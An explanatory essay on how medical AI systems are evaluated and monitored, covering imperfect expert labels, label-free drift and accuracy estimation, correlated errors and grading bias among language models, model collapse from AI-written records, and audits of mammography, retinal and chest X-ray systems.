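Even practicing experts produce labels that leave out part of what they know. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, watching 23 managers, most of them also radiologists, evaluate five AI tools. All five tools had high reported accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them out.

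Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing "know-what" from "know-how". Know-what is knowledge people can write down, such as a diagnosis of "malignant" or "benign". Know-how is the practical skill experts use to reach an answer and deal with their uncertainty about it. The tools learned from the recorded answers, which contain little of the know-how.

One tool estimated children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. Radiologists do this by comparing the X-ray with pictures in a medical atlas, but they use different atlases and methods, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. No further test can establish the correct age. A label such as "ten years and four months" is therefore one person's judgement by one method, even though it looks exact.

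Another tool looked for cancer on a single mammogram. Radiologists combine the image with much other information, and if they are worried they order more imaging or a biopsy. A biopsy gives a much better label than an opinion about the image, but only patients with suspicious findings get one. These labels are therefore selective again, and they leave out cancers that the radiologist overlooked.

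Errors in the labels can also make accuracy scores misleading. Suppose experts' yes-or-no labels are wrong in 10% of cases. A system that was always right would agree with them only 90% of the time. A system could score above 90% only by repeating some of the experts' mistakes, so a developer who picked the highest-scoring system might reject a more accurate one.

This evidence comes from one hospital, the tools date from 2019, and the hospital's assessment of them also relied on radiologists' judgement. The disappointing results came from comparing the tools with what experts do in practice, so they don't show that expert labels are useless. The hospital could make that comparison because its radiologists were still doing the work themselves.

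## Can performance be measured without new human labels?

Expert labels are slow, expensive and imperfect, so engineers have looked for ways to monitor a system without new ones. A hospital, for example, already has every incoming scan, the system's output and usually a confidence score, and it can cheaply run a second system on the same scans. This information can show that something has changed, but engineers have to assume something about the cause of the change to estimate accuracy from it.

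### Comparing new cases with old ones

A drift test compares recent cases with a reference set from a period when people checked the system. One common version takes 200 old scans and 200 new ones, describes each scan as a list of numbers, and measures the distance between the two groups. It then shuffles all 400 scans into two random groups and measures the distance again, repeating this 999 times. If almost none of the shuffled distances is as large as the original, the test raises an alarm.

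*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) suggests such tests for medical products already in use, because the hospitals using a product may have poorer images or different patients than those in its training data.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tried drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site Canadian hospital system. Their test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, but the model's average AUROC over 14 conditions hardly moved. They see the alarm as a reason to re-evaluate the model, which is sensible because the average can hide a decline in one condition.

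Drift tests also need many cases. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients, they could detect a 40% increase with samples of 4,000 images, but with samples of 500 they detected none of the increases they tried. The screening department with 100,000 scans a year would take about two weeks to collect 4,000, and a small clinic might take months. Sensitivity also varied in ways the researchers couldn't explain. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%.

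Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, designed a change that was certain to be harmless. A neural network turns each X-ray into a long list of internal numbers, and its last layer calculates the diagnoses from them. Some combinations of these numbers have no effect on the diagnoses, so the researchers altered only those. All 18 outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places, but a drift test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none.

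They also produced the opposite result with two other networks by shifting the outputs themselves. This worsened the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes. The test on internal numbers raised no alarm in six trials, while the test on outputs caught all four of the larger shifts.

These changes were artificial, and the two networks in the main experiment were less accurate than the researchers had required in advance. But the results rule out treating a drift alarm as a measure of harm. Across 30 image changes such as blur and lower contrast, the shift in average predicted probability was the best predictor of a worse Brier score, but it predicted the loss of AUROC less accurately than guessing the average loss.

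Tests of this kind cannot detect some harmful changes. If new medical guidelines change the diagnosis for patients with the same test results, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) doesn't, so the system gives the same outputs as before but some of them are now wrong. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated such changes in two domains, and none of the label-free signals it tracked changed at all. The paper rightly calls this a mathematical limit, since no calculation on X alone can reveal a change in P(Y|X).

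### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a system is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so an engineer could read its accuracy directly from its outputs.

Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers first adjust the stated probabilities using old labelled cases, but the adjustment may not hold for new ones. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that methods based on average confidence tend to overestimate a detector's performance when the data change.

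Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The method doesn't assume that the system's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the system got 100 of 1,000 old labelled cases wrong.

1. Give each old case a score for how sure the system was, such as its highest stated probability.
2. Find the threshold t that leaves as many cases below it as there were errors. Here, 100 cases must fall below t, which might be 0.72.
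3. Score the new unlabelled cases in the same way and count how many fall below 0.72.
4. Report that share as the estimated error rate. If 180 of 1,000 new cases fall below the threshold, the estimate is 18%, or an accuracy of 82%.

Some of the system's errors fall above the confidence threshold, and some of its correct answers fall below it. On the old cases these two groups are equal in size, and the method assumes they will stay equal. If a new scanner leads the system to make confident mistakes, the number of cases below 0.72 may not change.

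Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text benchmarks. These included artificially corrupted images and some changes taken from real use, so the assumption often holds well enough to be useful.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide in screening, so Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) also estimate sensitivity and positive predictive value. Their method, described in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjusts confidence separately for each class, such as "diseased" and "healthy". They report cutting estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. Their tests mainly cover changes in how images are taken.

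Estimating sensitivity this way requires estimating how many diseased people the system cleared. In the earlier screening example, the system clears 94,150 people, of whom 100 have the disease. If it is calibrated, it gives those 94,150 people an average disease probability of about 0.1%, which correctly implies 100 missed cases. If it then starts missing another 100 tumours because it doesn't recognise their appearance, it will probably give those patients a low probability too, so the estimate will stay near 100 when the true figure is 200.

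### Why no method works for every change

Garg and colleagues also proved that other methods share this weakness. Suppose an engineer knows everything about the old cases, including their labels, and everything about the new cases except their labels. Without further assumptions, she can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this information determines P(Y|X) for the new cases. Knowing P(Y|X) would also let her build the best possible predictor for those cases, so measuring accuracy is in general as hard as building that predictor.

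Suppose a system receives only one fact about each scan, whether it contains a shadow, and diagnoses disease if it does. Of 1,000 earlier patients, 200 had the disease. The scan showed a shadow in 180 of them and in 80 of the 800 healthy patients, so the system was 90% accurate. This month, 500 of 1,000 scans contain a shadow, up from 260. The increase has at least three possible explanations.

| What happened | Diseased patients | Flags that are right | Accuracy |
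|---|---|---|---|
| An outbreak made the disease more common | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| Another clinic began referring patients with shadows | 360 | 69% | 83% |
| A faulty scanner adds shadows to healthy patients' scans | 200 | 36% | 66% |

The unlabelled data are the same in every row. In the outbreak, sick people look as they did before, but there are more of them. With the referrals, a shadow carries the same risk of disease as before. The system's confidence was perfectly calibrated on the old patients, and it averages 83% in every row. As an estimate of accuracy, that is right for the referrals, too low for the outbreak and much too high for the faulty scanner.

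According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume that P(Y|X) hasn't changed, as in the referral case. An engineer may have good reasons to assume this, such as a letter from the other clinic, but those reasons have to come from outside the data.

### What agreement between systems is worth

Another approach is to use a second model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) blends the outputs of the system under test with those of an outside model, and estimates accuracy from how closely the system agrees with the blend. It reports substantial improvements over methods that use only the system's own outputs. The outside model helps more when its mistakes differ from the system's.

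Suppose two systems are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of cases and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. The table shows how these figures change if the systems err on the same cases more often.

| Cases on which both are wrong | Cases on which they agree | Agreed answers that are wrong | Share of one system's errors that disagreement reveals |
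|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 82% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 4% | 88% | 4.5% | 60% |
| 8% | 96% | 8.3% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |

When two systems come to share more of their errors, they agree more often, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right. An engineer who saw agreement rise from 82% to 96% might think that both systems had improved, when they were no more accurate and only shared more errors. Two systems that were each 98% accurate and made independent errors would also agree on 96% of cases, but only 0.04% of their agreed answers would be wrong.

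A standard correction compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For the systems that err together on 8% of cases, k is (0.96 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.78, while for independent errors it is 0. But calculating the expected agreement of 82% requires knowing that both systems are 90% accurate, and the engineer needs labels to know that.

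### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Most measurements of shared errors come from large language models, which are easy to compare because many have answered the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models from different companies.

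Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They used a refined version of k that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' stated probabilities into account.

Newer models show a strong correlation too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses, and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

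n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. The three frontier models count as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open models, with ρ at 0.21, count as 3.5. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, and doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. The three frontier models' majority vote was 93% accurate, far better than that of the ten open judges.

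Errors in the reference labels could explain part of this correlation. If a label is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and two judges are really right 95% of the time with independent errors. Both will appear about 91% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.40. The apparent correlation between one of them and a weaker judge that is right 66% of the time will be only 0.08. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, and 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. They found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they report this only for the ten open judges, whose own errors far outnumber any label errors. An expert could find out whether label errors matter here by re-reading the pairs that every frontier model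 got "wrong".

Label errors don't explain every result of this kind. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found that 30 answers drawn from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

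In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was correct on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is even cheaper, but its answers can agree and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 36% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but a small check on three newer Claude models found similar overconfidence.

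### Models as graders

Companies often use one language model to grade another's answers. Without an answer key, the grader can only compare each answer with its own, so on yes-or-no questions the score is roughly the rate at which the two models agree. A grader that is 90% accurate would give an equally accurate system a score of 82% if their errors were independent, but 96% if both were wrong on 8% of the questions. It would give a system that was always right only 90%.

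When Kim and colleagues used leaderboard models as graders, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from a larger set of models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across all the graders, the correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the grader averaged 0.84. Much of that correlation arises because more accurate models are also more alike, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy.

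When developers retrain a system on answers that its grader approved, the system becomes more like the grader, so its score can rise even if its accuracy doesn't.

### Can internal signals give an earlier warning?

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, claims that model collapse can be detected earlier from a model's internal signals than from the standard measures. The main signal is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its predictions over possible next words. Entropy is low when the model gives one word most of the probability, and calculating it requires only a fixed set of prompts. The standard measure is perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

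In five runs, Zhang repeatedly trained a small model on children's stories it had generated. Entropy fell below half its starting value at a median of generation 4, and perplexity showed collapse in generation 6. The entropy warning came first in all five runs.

This lead depends heavily on the definitions. Zhang counts collapse as visible only when perplexity exceeds five times its lowest value so far and never comes back down. The warning rule is also flexible, since Zhang could use a second internal signal when entropy was "ambiguous". The training text also became entirely synthetic in generation 4, as planned, so an engineer who knew where the text came from would have had the same warning.

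The paper's results for a larger model, GPT-2, allow a check. Half of the starting entropy is 1.74.

| Generation | Entropy, no real text kept | Perplexity | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

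Without real text, entropy first drops below 1.74 in generation 4. Perplexity doesn't pass five times its low of 23.0 until generation 7, so under the rule entropy has a lead of three generations. But perplexity has already more than doubled from its low by generation 4, which anyone watching it would have noticed. With 10% real text, entropy drops below 1.74 in generation 2, which would have been a false alarm because the model never collapses and ends with a lower perplexity than it started with.

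Entropy fell by 24% in the first two generations while perplexity was still improving. But in another GPT-2 run, where Zhang used the signal to limit the share of synthetic text, entropy fell by 29% over ten generations and the model didn't collapse. A fall of that size therefore doesn't predict collapse.

Zhang also used the signal to control training on the stories, which prevented collapse. But a randomly shuffled signal worked about as well, with a final perplexity of 11.6 against 11.9 for the real one, and a constant 27% of synthetic text did slightly better, at 10.9. Zhang replies that nobody would know the right constant in advance and that a signal could adapt to changing conditions. That may be true, but the experiment kept conditions the same. The claim that models become steadily harder to repair rests on a single run, and even in that run the generation 4 model recovered better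 than the generation 2 model.

*Entropy Collapse* (2025) claims the opposite. It proves that in an abstract model of systems with feedback, diversity drops suddenly, so entropy can't give an early warning. But GPT-2's entropy fell over several generations, which doesn't look like a sudden drop. Entropy is easy enough to compute that it's worth recording, but neither paper establishes how much warning it gives.

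### What the alarms are good for

One advantage of label-free signals over outcomes is that successful treatment doesn't directly distort them. In the ward example, treating flagged patients and changing a laboratory test had the same effect on measured accuracy. A drift test on the blood results would probably detect the laboratory change but shouldn't react to treatment given after the prediction. The distinction is less clear if the system makes repeated predictions for the same patient, because treatment then changes the later inputs.

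If two systems give different answers to a case, at least one of them is wrong. Two systems that disagree on 18% of cases must therefore have error rates that add up to at least 18%, so at least one of them is wrong on 9% of cases or more. This holds whether or not their errors are independent. Agreement doesn't guarantee low error rates, because two systems that always agree could both be wrong every time.

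An alarm is most useful for deciding when to collect labels and which cases to label. In the shadow example, a radiologist could examine 50 randomly chosen flagged patients without seeing the system's output, and order further tests where the scan isn't enough. She would expect to confirm about 45 diagnoses in an outbreak, 35 if another clinic had referred the patients, and 18 if the scanner was faulty. Her count would usually be enough to identify the right explanation, which could not be done with unlabelled scans alone, even a million of them.

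## What does the record in medical diagnosis show?

American radiologists have used software to help find breast cancer since 1998, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, approved computer-aided detection. The software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the radiologist decides whether any need further tests. Large studies in 2007 and 2015 found that the software didn't make radiologists more accurate, but by the time of the second study, radiologists were using it on most American screening mammograms.

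*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how computer-aided detection software spread. In 2001, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for its use. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The software eventually cost the United States more than $400 million a year.

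### Why the answer took 17 years

The early evidence came mostly from test sets, collections of old mammograms with a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. In one such test, described in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, nineteen radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had a cancer that the original screening had missed. With detection software, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it. They also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women for further tests, up from 16.9%.

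That works out at about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, in a test where a quarter of the women had cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 1,000 has a cancer that the radiologist misses and that is found within a year. If the software had the same effects there, it would produce about 1,000 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. Radiologists avoid this by dismissing nearly all of the software's marks. Lehman and colleagues estimate that even under the most optimistic assumptions about the software, it makes 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer it reveals.

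Researchers therefore had to study what radiologists did with the marks in real clinics, where cancer is rare. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and his colleagues published a study of over 429,000 mammograms, which found more false positives and biopsies with the software and lower overall accuracy, according to MDedge, a medical news publisher. But only seven of the 43 facilities had adopted the software, and only 156 women screened with it had cancer. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could easily have been chance. Confirming a gain of that size would take about 1,800 cancers with the software and as many without it, or some 700,000 mammograms. The researchers themselves estimated 750,000.

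Supporters could also argue that the 2007 results were out of date. Clinics were replacing film with digital images, and many radiologists in the study were still learning to use the software. A large randomised trial didn't settle the matter. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) assigned 31,057 women to test whether one radiologist with the software could match two radiologists. It didn't test whether the software helps a radiologist who already works alone.

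Lehman and colleagues used 625,625 mammograms from 2003 to 2009, all of them digital. They linked them to cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cancers missed per 1,000 mammograms | 0.76 | 0.62 |

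Chance could explain each of these differences. The results were similar when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software. The software did help radiologists find more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 per 1,000 instead of 0.9), an early growth confined to the milk ducts, but not more invasive cancers.

Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. An earlier experiment found that radiologists overlook visible cancers more often when the software hasn't marked them, which may explain the difference. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the difference in sensitivity because it comes from a subgroup, and radiologists may have chosen the software for harder cases.

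In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a 2015 commentary on these results, Fenton urged Congress to stop the payments. He also argued that society shouldn't invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies have shown that they work in practice. But such studies need many clinics that use the technology and many that don't, and once insurers pay for it, fewer clinics go without it.

### Interval cancers as delayed labels

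The missed cancers in the table are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They are unusually good labels because the diagnosis doesn't depend on the software that cleared the woman, who typically notices a symptom and has a biopsy. Treatment doesn't distort the count either, as it can with risk alarms, because doctors don't treat a missed cancer until they diagnose it.

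However, interval cancers appear late and in small numbers. If the rate is about 0.7 per 1,000, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would have about 70. If misses rose by a fifth, it would have 84. Even if nothing had changed, the counts for two successive years would differ by at least 14 about one time in four. The count also leaves out missed tumours that grow too slowly to cause symptoms before the cut-off, so measured sensitivity is somewhat too high.

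Newer AI systems learn from large collections of mammograms, so results for the older software are weak evidence of the newer systems' accuracy. But monitoring them still depends on the same labels, which are slow to arrive. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that processed about 593,000 examinations in Moscow in 2021 and 2022. The AI read each mammogram before a radiologist did. Each month an expert reviewed a random sample of examinations, 20 at first and 80 in later months, for a total of 1,160.

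A random sample is a good start, but this one gives little information about missed cancers because radiologists had rated only 42 of the 1,160 examinations as suspicious or highly suspicious, about three in a monthly sample of 80. Only one expert at a time checked the sample, and that expert graded the AI's output instead of reading the mammogram independently. In the 15th month a new expert took over and the system's score dipped, which Vasilev and colleagues attribute to the change of expert. But the developer installed a major update in the same month, which could equally have caused the dip.

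The study's accuracy figures come from a fixed set of 100 mammograms, half of them abnormal. Sensitivity rose from 62% to 85% over five tests. Between tests, the developer received a report and changed the system, so part of the improvement may be specific to those 100 cases. Sensitivity is also measured only on the abnormal mammograms, so the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

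Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't collect data on interval cancers. They cite two prospective studies in which AI screening found at least as many cancers as the standard method. These results are encouraging, but a higher detection rate doesn't prove that fewer dangerous cancers are missed. The older software also found more ductal carcinoma in situ, but the rate of interval cancers didn't fall. Moscow's compulsory health insurance began to pay for the AI readings in January 2023, again before anyone had counted the cancers this system missed.

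### A random audit of eye screening in India

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. Early treatment of this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can prevent blindness. Since 2018, Aravind Eye Hospitals in southern India have worked with Google and Verily, a health technology company, on a system that checks photographs of the eye for this damage. The system refers a patient to a specialist if it finds moderate or worse retinopathy or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina, or if it can't grade the photograph.

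In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked the system after it had screened about 600,000 patients. Roughly once a quarter, they drew about 400 images at random from everywhere the system was in use. Three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 in the United States graded each image. The published results cover 4,537 Aravind patients at 45 sites, screened between January 2019 and July 2023.

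| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | Any sight-threatening disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the sample | 146 | 398 |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Cases the system didn't refer | 0% | 3.7% |

The system graded four of the most serious cases as moderate, so its sensitivity for identifying serious cases was below 100%. It still referred every serious case, because a moderate grade is enough for a referral.

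The audit could find errors that screening departments normally never see because its sample included patients the system had cleared. The 3.7% in the last column is about 15 people, which would scale up to about 2,000 among 600,000 patients, although the system may have referred some of them because of their other eye. The audit found no misses among 146 serious cases, but a true miss rate of 2% could also produce that result. Brant and colleagues estimate that the system has referred at least 22,200 patients with serious disease. If it missed 2% of such patients, about 450 would have gone without a referral.

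The audit probably overstates the system's accuracy a little. The researchers kept only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which removed some of the hardest cases. If the graders had failed to agree on a tenth of the diseased images, and the system caught only 70% of those, its sensitivity would be about 94% instead of 97%. The accuracy figures also leave out images that couldn't be graded. The system rejected 20.9% of photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, while the experts rejected 13.1%. Patients whose photographs are rejected get a referral, so the rejections add work for specialists rather than causing missed disease.

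The experts also worked from the same photographs as the system, so their labels can omit some of the same problems that the system misses. Neither will detect damage outside the camera's field of view. Swelling near the centre of the retina is easier to detect with a different kind of scan, which the screening sites didn't have.

For monitoring, the article's main weakness is that it pools four and a half years into one result. That result shows that the system was accurate on average but not whether it was getting better or worse. The sample contained only about eight serious cases per quarter, too few to reveal a moderate decline in any single quarter. Comparing the first two years with the last two would have been more informative.

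Even so, this is the strongest monitoring evidence in this section. It took about 13,600 expert gradings, and the sample was less than 1% of the patients. Brant and colleagues call the process costly but recommend that every company that sells medical AI publish such data. Many of the researchers work for Google, so the audit isn't independent of the developer. The researchers believe theirs is the first large report of this kind for any approved AI device in ophthalmology. If they are right, none existed for the first seven years after the FDA approved an autonomous system. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that the manufacturer of that American system reports its use in over 1,000 clinics.

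### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

AI can already report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. The company Oxipit received the first European certification for a system that does this when it finds no abnormality. Such systems are attractive because radiologists are scarce. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, the United Kingdom has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report.

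To make these systems safe, developers set the threshold so that a system clears an X-ray only when its confidence is very high. The article cites studies in which sensitivity was above 99%, but specificity was only 28% to 67%. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal and the system catches 99% of them. It wrongly clears five abnormal X-rays and correctly clears 140 to 335 normal ones, depending on its specificity. Between 1.5% and 3.4% of the X-rays it clears are therefore abnormal, and radiologists still have to read at least 660 of the 1,000.

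Discrepancy audits compare a second radiologist's reading with the first one's report, so they can't check X-rays that the AI cleared as normal and no radiologist reported. The article suggests instead that radiologists report a random selection of these X-rays. It warns against relying on reports of harm, because staff rarely file them for medical devices.

Such an audit would also need an agreed definition of "normal". An older patient with chronic lung disease may have an X-ray that is normal for them but would be worrying in a healthy 20-year-old. Definitions vary between studies, and some count minor changes as unremarkable. If a hospital's radiologists use a stricter definition than the developer did, an audit will record differences in definition as errors.

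Removing the normal X-rays would also leave the radiologists who do the checking with mostly abnormal cases. This could change how readily they call an X-ray abnormal, and trainees would get less practice at recognising healthy lungs. The article proposes giving radiologists some normal X-rays at random and letting trainees write second reports on X-rays the AI has cleared. If the radiologists and trainees read these X-rays without seeing the AI's answer, their reports could also be used to audit the AI.

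In the United Kingdom, autonomous reporting was still illegal when the article appeared in April 2026. The regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report. They also define a report as a clinical evaluation, which includes considering the reason for the X-ray. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. Data protection law also lets patients opt out of significant decisions made entirely by a machine. Nobody has settled whether the manufacturer or the hospital would be liable for a mistake.

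The law therefore still requires a radiologist's report for every X-ray. This requirement preserves the staff and routine that an audit needs, even if some radiologists simply agree with an AI's draft. The article favours eventually changing the regulations, provided that regulators first agree on safety standards and on how to monitor the systems after deployment.

### Models trained on AI-written records

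In all of these cases, the software reads images, and people can check its readings against other evidence. AI also writes medical records, which developers later use to train new models. In a January 2026 preprint, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues tested what could happen if this continued without any human-written text.

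They trained a baseline model, generation 0, on real records. It wrote a full set of artificial records, which they used to train generation 1, and so on through generation 4. Each generation started from the same general-purpose model, so any damage had to come from the data.

The researchers repeated this with several kinds of record. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports and on 790 notes from various specialties. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients in Beijing. Other experiments used 9,464 hospital discharge summaries and 5,534 X-ray images.

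The experiment closest to diagnosis used 9,781 chest X-rays. A model learned to write a report for each one. Every generation of the model was trained on the same real images, but with artificial reports.

| | Generation 0 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 8,186 | 94 |
| Share of reports that were unique | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Average detection of five critical findings | 80% | 8% |
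| False reassurance | 13.3% | 40.3% |

False reassurance means that a report stated "no acute findings" although the patient had a critical condition. The figure of 40.3% seems too low for a model that detects only 8% of critical findings. It is probably a share of all reports, including those on healthy patients, in which case the rate of false reassurance among ill patients would be much higher.

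Reports stayed about 68 words long on average, so a manager who checked only their length would have noticed nothing. Checking vocabulary would also have been misleading in the glaucoma experiment, because the number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456 while the terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant to medicine.

Two physicians also edited 100 discharge summaries, 25 from each of four generations of models, without knowing which model had written each one. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% from the next generation and an average of 87.6% from the last two. He et al. argue that human reviewers who are short of time will miss unsafe text when it is fluent. That may be true, but this test doesn't show it, because the physicians noticed the problems and rewrote most of the text.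 Even the best model's summaries were poor, since the physicians had to change more than half of the text.

### How far to trust these results

The preprint contains several contradictions. For example, it gives the fall in a combined safety score as 55% in one place and 70% in another. The scores it reports, 0.843 and 0.381, imply a fall of 55%. A fall of 70% would put the final score at about 0.25, which isn't possible because, on the paper's other figures, detection of critical findings and the rate of invented findings alone would contribute about 0.29.

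For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the preprint states both that detection fell from 82% to 30% and that it rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. Only the fall fits the average in the table, because a detection rate of 95% for one of the five findings would bring the average to at least 19%. The rise may be a counting error. The researchers searched for the names of conditions and checked the preceding 30 characters for a negation. In a sentence such as "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" is more than 30 characters before "pneumothorax", so a healthy report could be counted as detecting one. The share of generation 4 reports that described the X-ray as normal was also 95.2%, which fits this explanation.

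Other figures are also inconsistent. The baseline share of normal reports is 60% in one place and 40.1% in another, and the baseline vocabulary in a further experiment appears as both 3,611 and 6,025 words. The discrepancies don't change the direction of the main results, but the exact numbers need checking before anyone relies on them.

A bigger limitation is that the main experiments included no new human text after generation 0, whereas hospitals still have doctors who write and correct notes. The models were also small, and He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination in practice may be more gradual. Their experiments with mixed data are therefore more relevant to hospitals. In these, the researchers trained GPT-2 on 5,000 X-ray reports in each round, varied how many were real, and measured perplexity on real reports, where lower is better.

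| Reports used in each round | Perplexity after four rounds |
|---|---|
| All real (generation 0) | About 5.4 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| None real | 211.5 |
| None real, with the number of reports growing to 25,000 | 346.6 |

Even 25% real text prevented almost all of the damage on this measure, which agrees with earlier research on model collapse. Adding more artificial reports didn't help. He and colleagues conclude that it made things worse, but the figure of 211.5 has a stated spread of plus or minus 209, so the difference between the last two rows may not be meaningful.

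The models' own writing recovered much less. With 25% real text, the final model used 43 different words, fewer than the 62 it used with no real text. When the researchers also selected the artificial reports that most resembled real ones and favoured unusual real reports, the number rose to 93, still a tiny fraction of the original vocabulary. A model could therefore remain fairly good at predicting real reports while the reports it writes become almost useless as training data.

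### How much of the medical record does AI write?

The danger to real records depends on how much AI-written text they contain. He and colleagues cite figures showing that 31.5% of US hospitals had introduced generative AI into clinical work and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. These figures don't measure how much text is AI-written, since a hospital could use AI for every discharge summary or only for a few letters.

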